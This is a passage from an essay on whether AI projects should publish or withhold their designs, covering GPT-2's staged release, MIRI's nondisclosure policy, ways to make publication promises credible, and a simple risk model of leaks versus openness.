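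The cryptographic weaknesses may not stay secret for long either. If two laboratories found such weaknesses separately, a third could too, and everyone with a strong model now knows there is something to find. Researchers who discover a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days before they publish, which presses the maker to fix the flaw and limits how long anyone can exploit it in secret. Replacing cryptography takes years, so 90 days would be reckless here. But without a deadline, a government that learned the method could quietly use it to read other people's messages.

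### GPT-2 and staged release

A project can also choose when to open. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In February it announced the model but held back the full version, fearing people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse and let partner institutions study the larger versions.

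By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the version already public and 6.07 for the one before it. Releasing in stages made this comparison possible, and the results gave OpenAI a decent reason to think that releasing the full model would add little risk.

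The delay's effect also depended on what other people released. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model's weights, two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could then download a close substitute for OpenAI's model.

Nobody could be sure in February 2019 that GPT-2 was harmless, so taking nine months to check was reasonable. Many researchers thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity, and the model does look harmless now. A weakness of the approach was that OpenAI could stop after any stage. In 2020 the company offered GPT-3 through an interface to its own computers and never published the weights.

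### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, by contrast became less open. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would publish a result only after a specific decision to do so. Soares did not want to help anyone build dangerous AI sooner. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each new idea was safe to share.

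MIRI continued to explain its goals and its views about risk publicly, so it was open about strategic matters and closed about technical ones, roughly as Bostrom's judgements would suggest. In December 2020 it reported that the research had gone less well than hoped and that it was changing course. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

Without the secrecy, a critic might have shown the researchers early that their approach would fail, or the problem may simply have been too hard. Outsiders can't tell which, or whether the policy kept anything dangerous out of the wrong hands. Donors had the same difficulty when deciding whether to fund more of the work, because a closed project that produces no results looks much like one that is hiding good ones.

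### What would make a promise to open credible

OpenCog's founders started closed and opened their design later, while OpenAI did roughly the reverse. Starting closed is safer for a seed AI, though it delays outside criticism. However, the public can see when an open project stops publishing, but not when a closed one quietly decides never to publish.

A promise to publish "when it is safe" has little force, because the team decides what is safe. It is better to tie the promise to a date or to an event that outsiders can observe, such as the sale of the company. Some software firms already commit to a date. Under the Business Source License, anyone can read a program's code immediately but may not use it freely in production. After a fixed period of up to four years, the licence becomes an open-source one. The promise is credible because the public already has the code.

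If the design is secret, the team of ten could leave it with an independent agent, with instructions to publish it on the agreed date. Business customers sometimes require a supplier to deposit its source code in this way, and the agent hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. The team could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short number calculated from them that would be different if anyone altered them. People could later check that they had received the version the team deposited, but not that the team had been running that version.

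The deposit would be one more copy for someone to steal. A worse problem is that automatic publication would stop the team from changing its mind if the design proved dangerous, which was its reason for waiting. The team could hand the choice to people who gain nothing from secrecy, such as a panel that can postpone publication for a limited time and must give its reasons. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a panel would need its own staff, members who do not also run the company, and the right to go to court.

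### When publishing would be safer

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe that rogue groups add if they get the system, and let *k* be the chance that it escapes from a closed team anyway. Publishing adds *r*, while staying closed adds *kr*. Racing aside, publishing is therefore safer only if it cuts the project's own risk of failure or abuse by more than *r*(1 − *k*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 5% and *k* is 40%. Openness then has to cut the project's own risk by more than 3 percentage points. If the closed team had a 10% chance of failing or abusing its power, outside readers would have to bring that below 7%. The table gives the cut needed for other values.

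| Chance of escape, *k* | Cut needed if *r* = 1% | Cut needed if *r* = 5% | Cut needed if *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 point | 5 points | 20 points |
| 20% | 0.8 | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 3 | 12 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |

*k* depends heavily on how long the secret has to last. With ten people and a 1% chance of a leak per person per year, *k* is about 10% over one year, 39% over five and 87% over twenty. If *r* is 5%, the cut needed is 4.5 percentage points over one year, 3 over five and 0.7 over twenty. People who expect a fast takeoff soon after the team succeeds should therefore require a much larger cut from openness than people who expect decades of slow progress.

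In the formula, a leak in the nineteenth year does as much harm as publication today. If people build defences in the meantime, a late leak should do less harm. If it did half as much, the cut needed at *k* = 40% would be 4 points instead of 3.

On the same figures, six assessors who stayed for five years, each as likely to leak as a team member, would raise *k* from about 39% to 55% and add about 0.8 points of risk. Suppose publishing would cut the project's own risk by 4 points and the assessors would cut it by only 2. Compared with staying fully closed, publishing would then lower total risk by about 1 point and the assessors by about 1.2. The assessors would be slightly better, unless the team ignored enough of their advice to shrink the 2-point cut to less than about 1.8.
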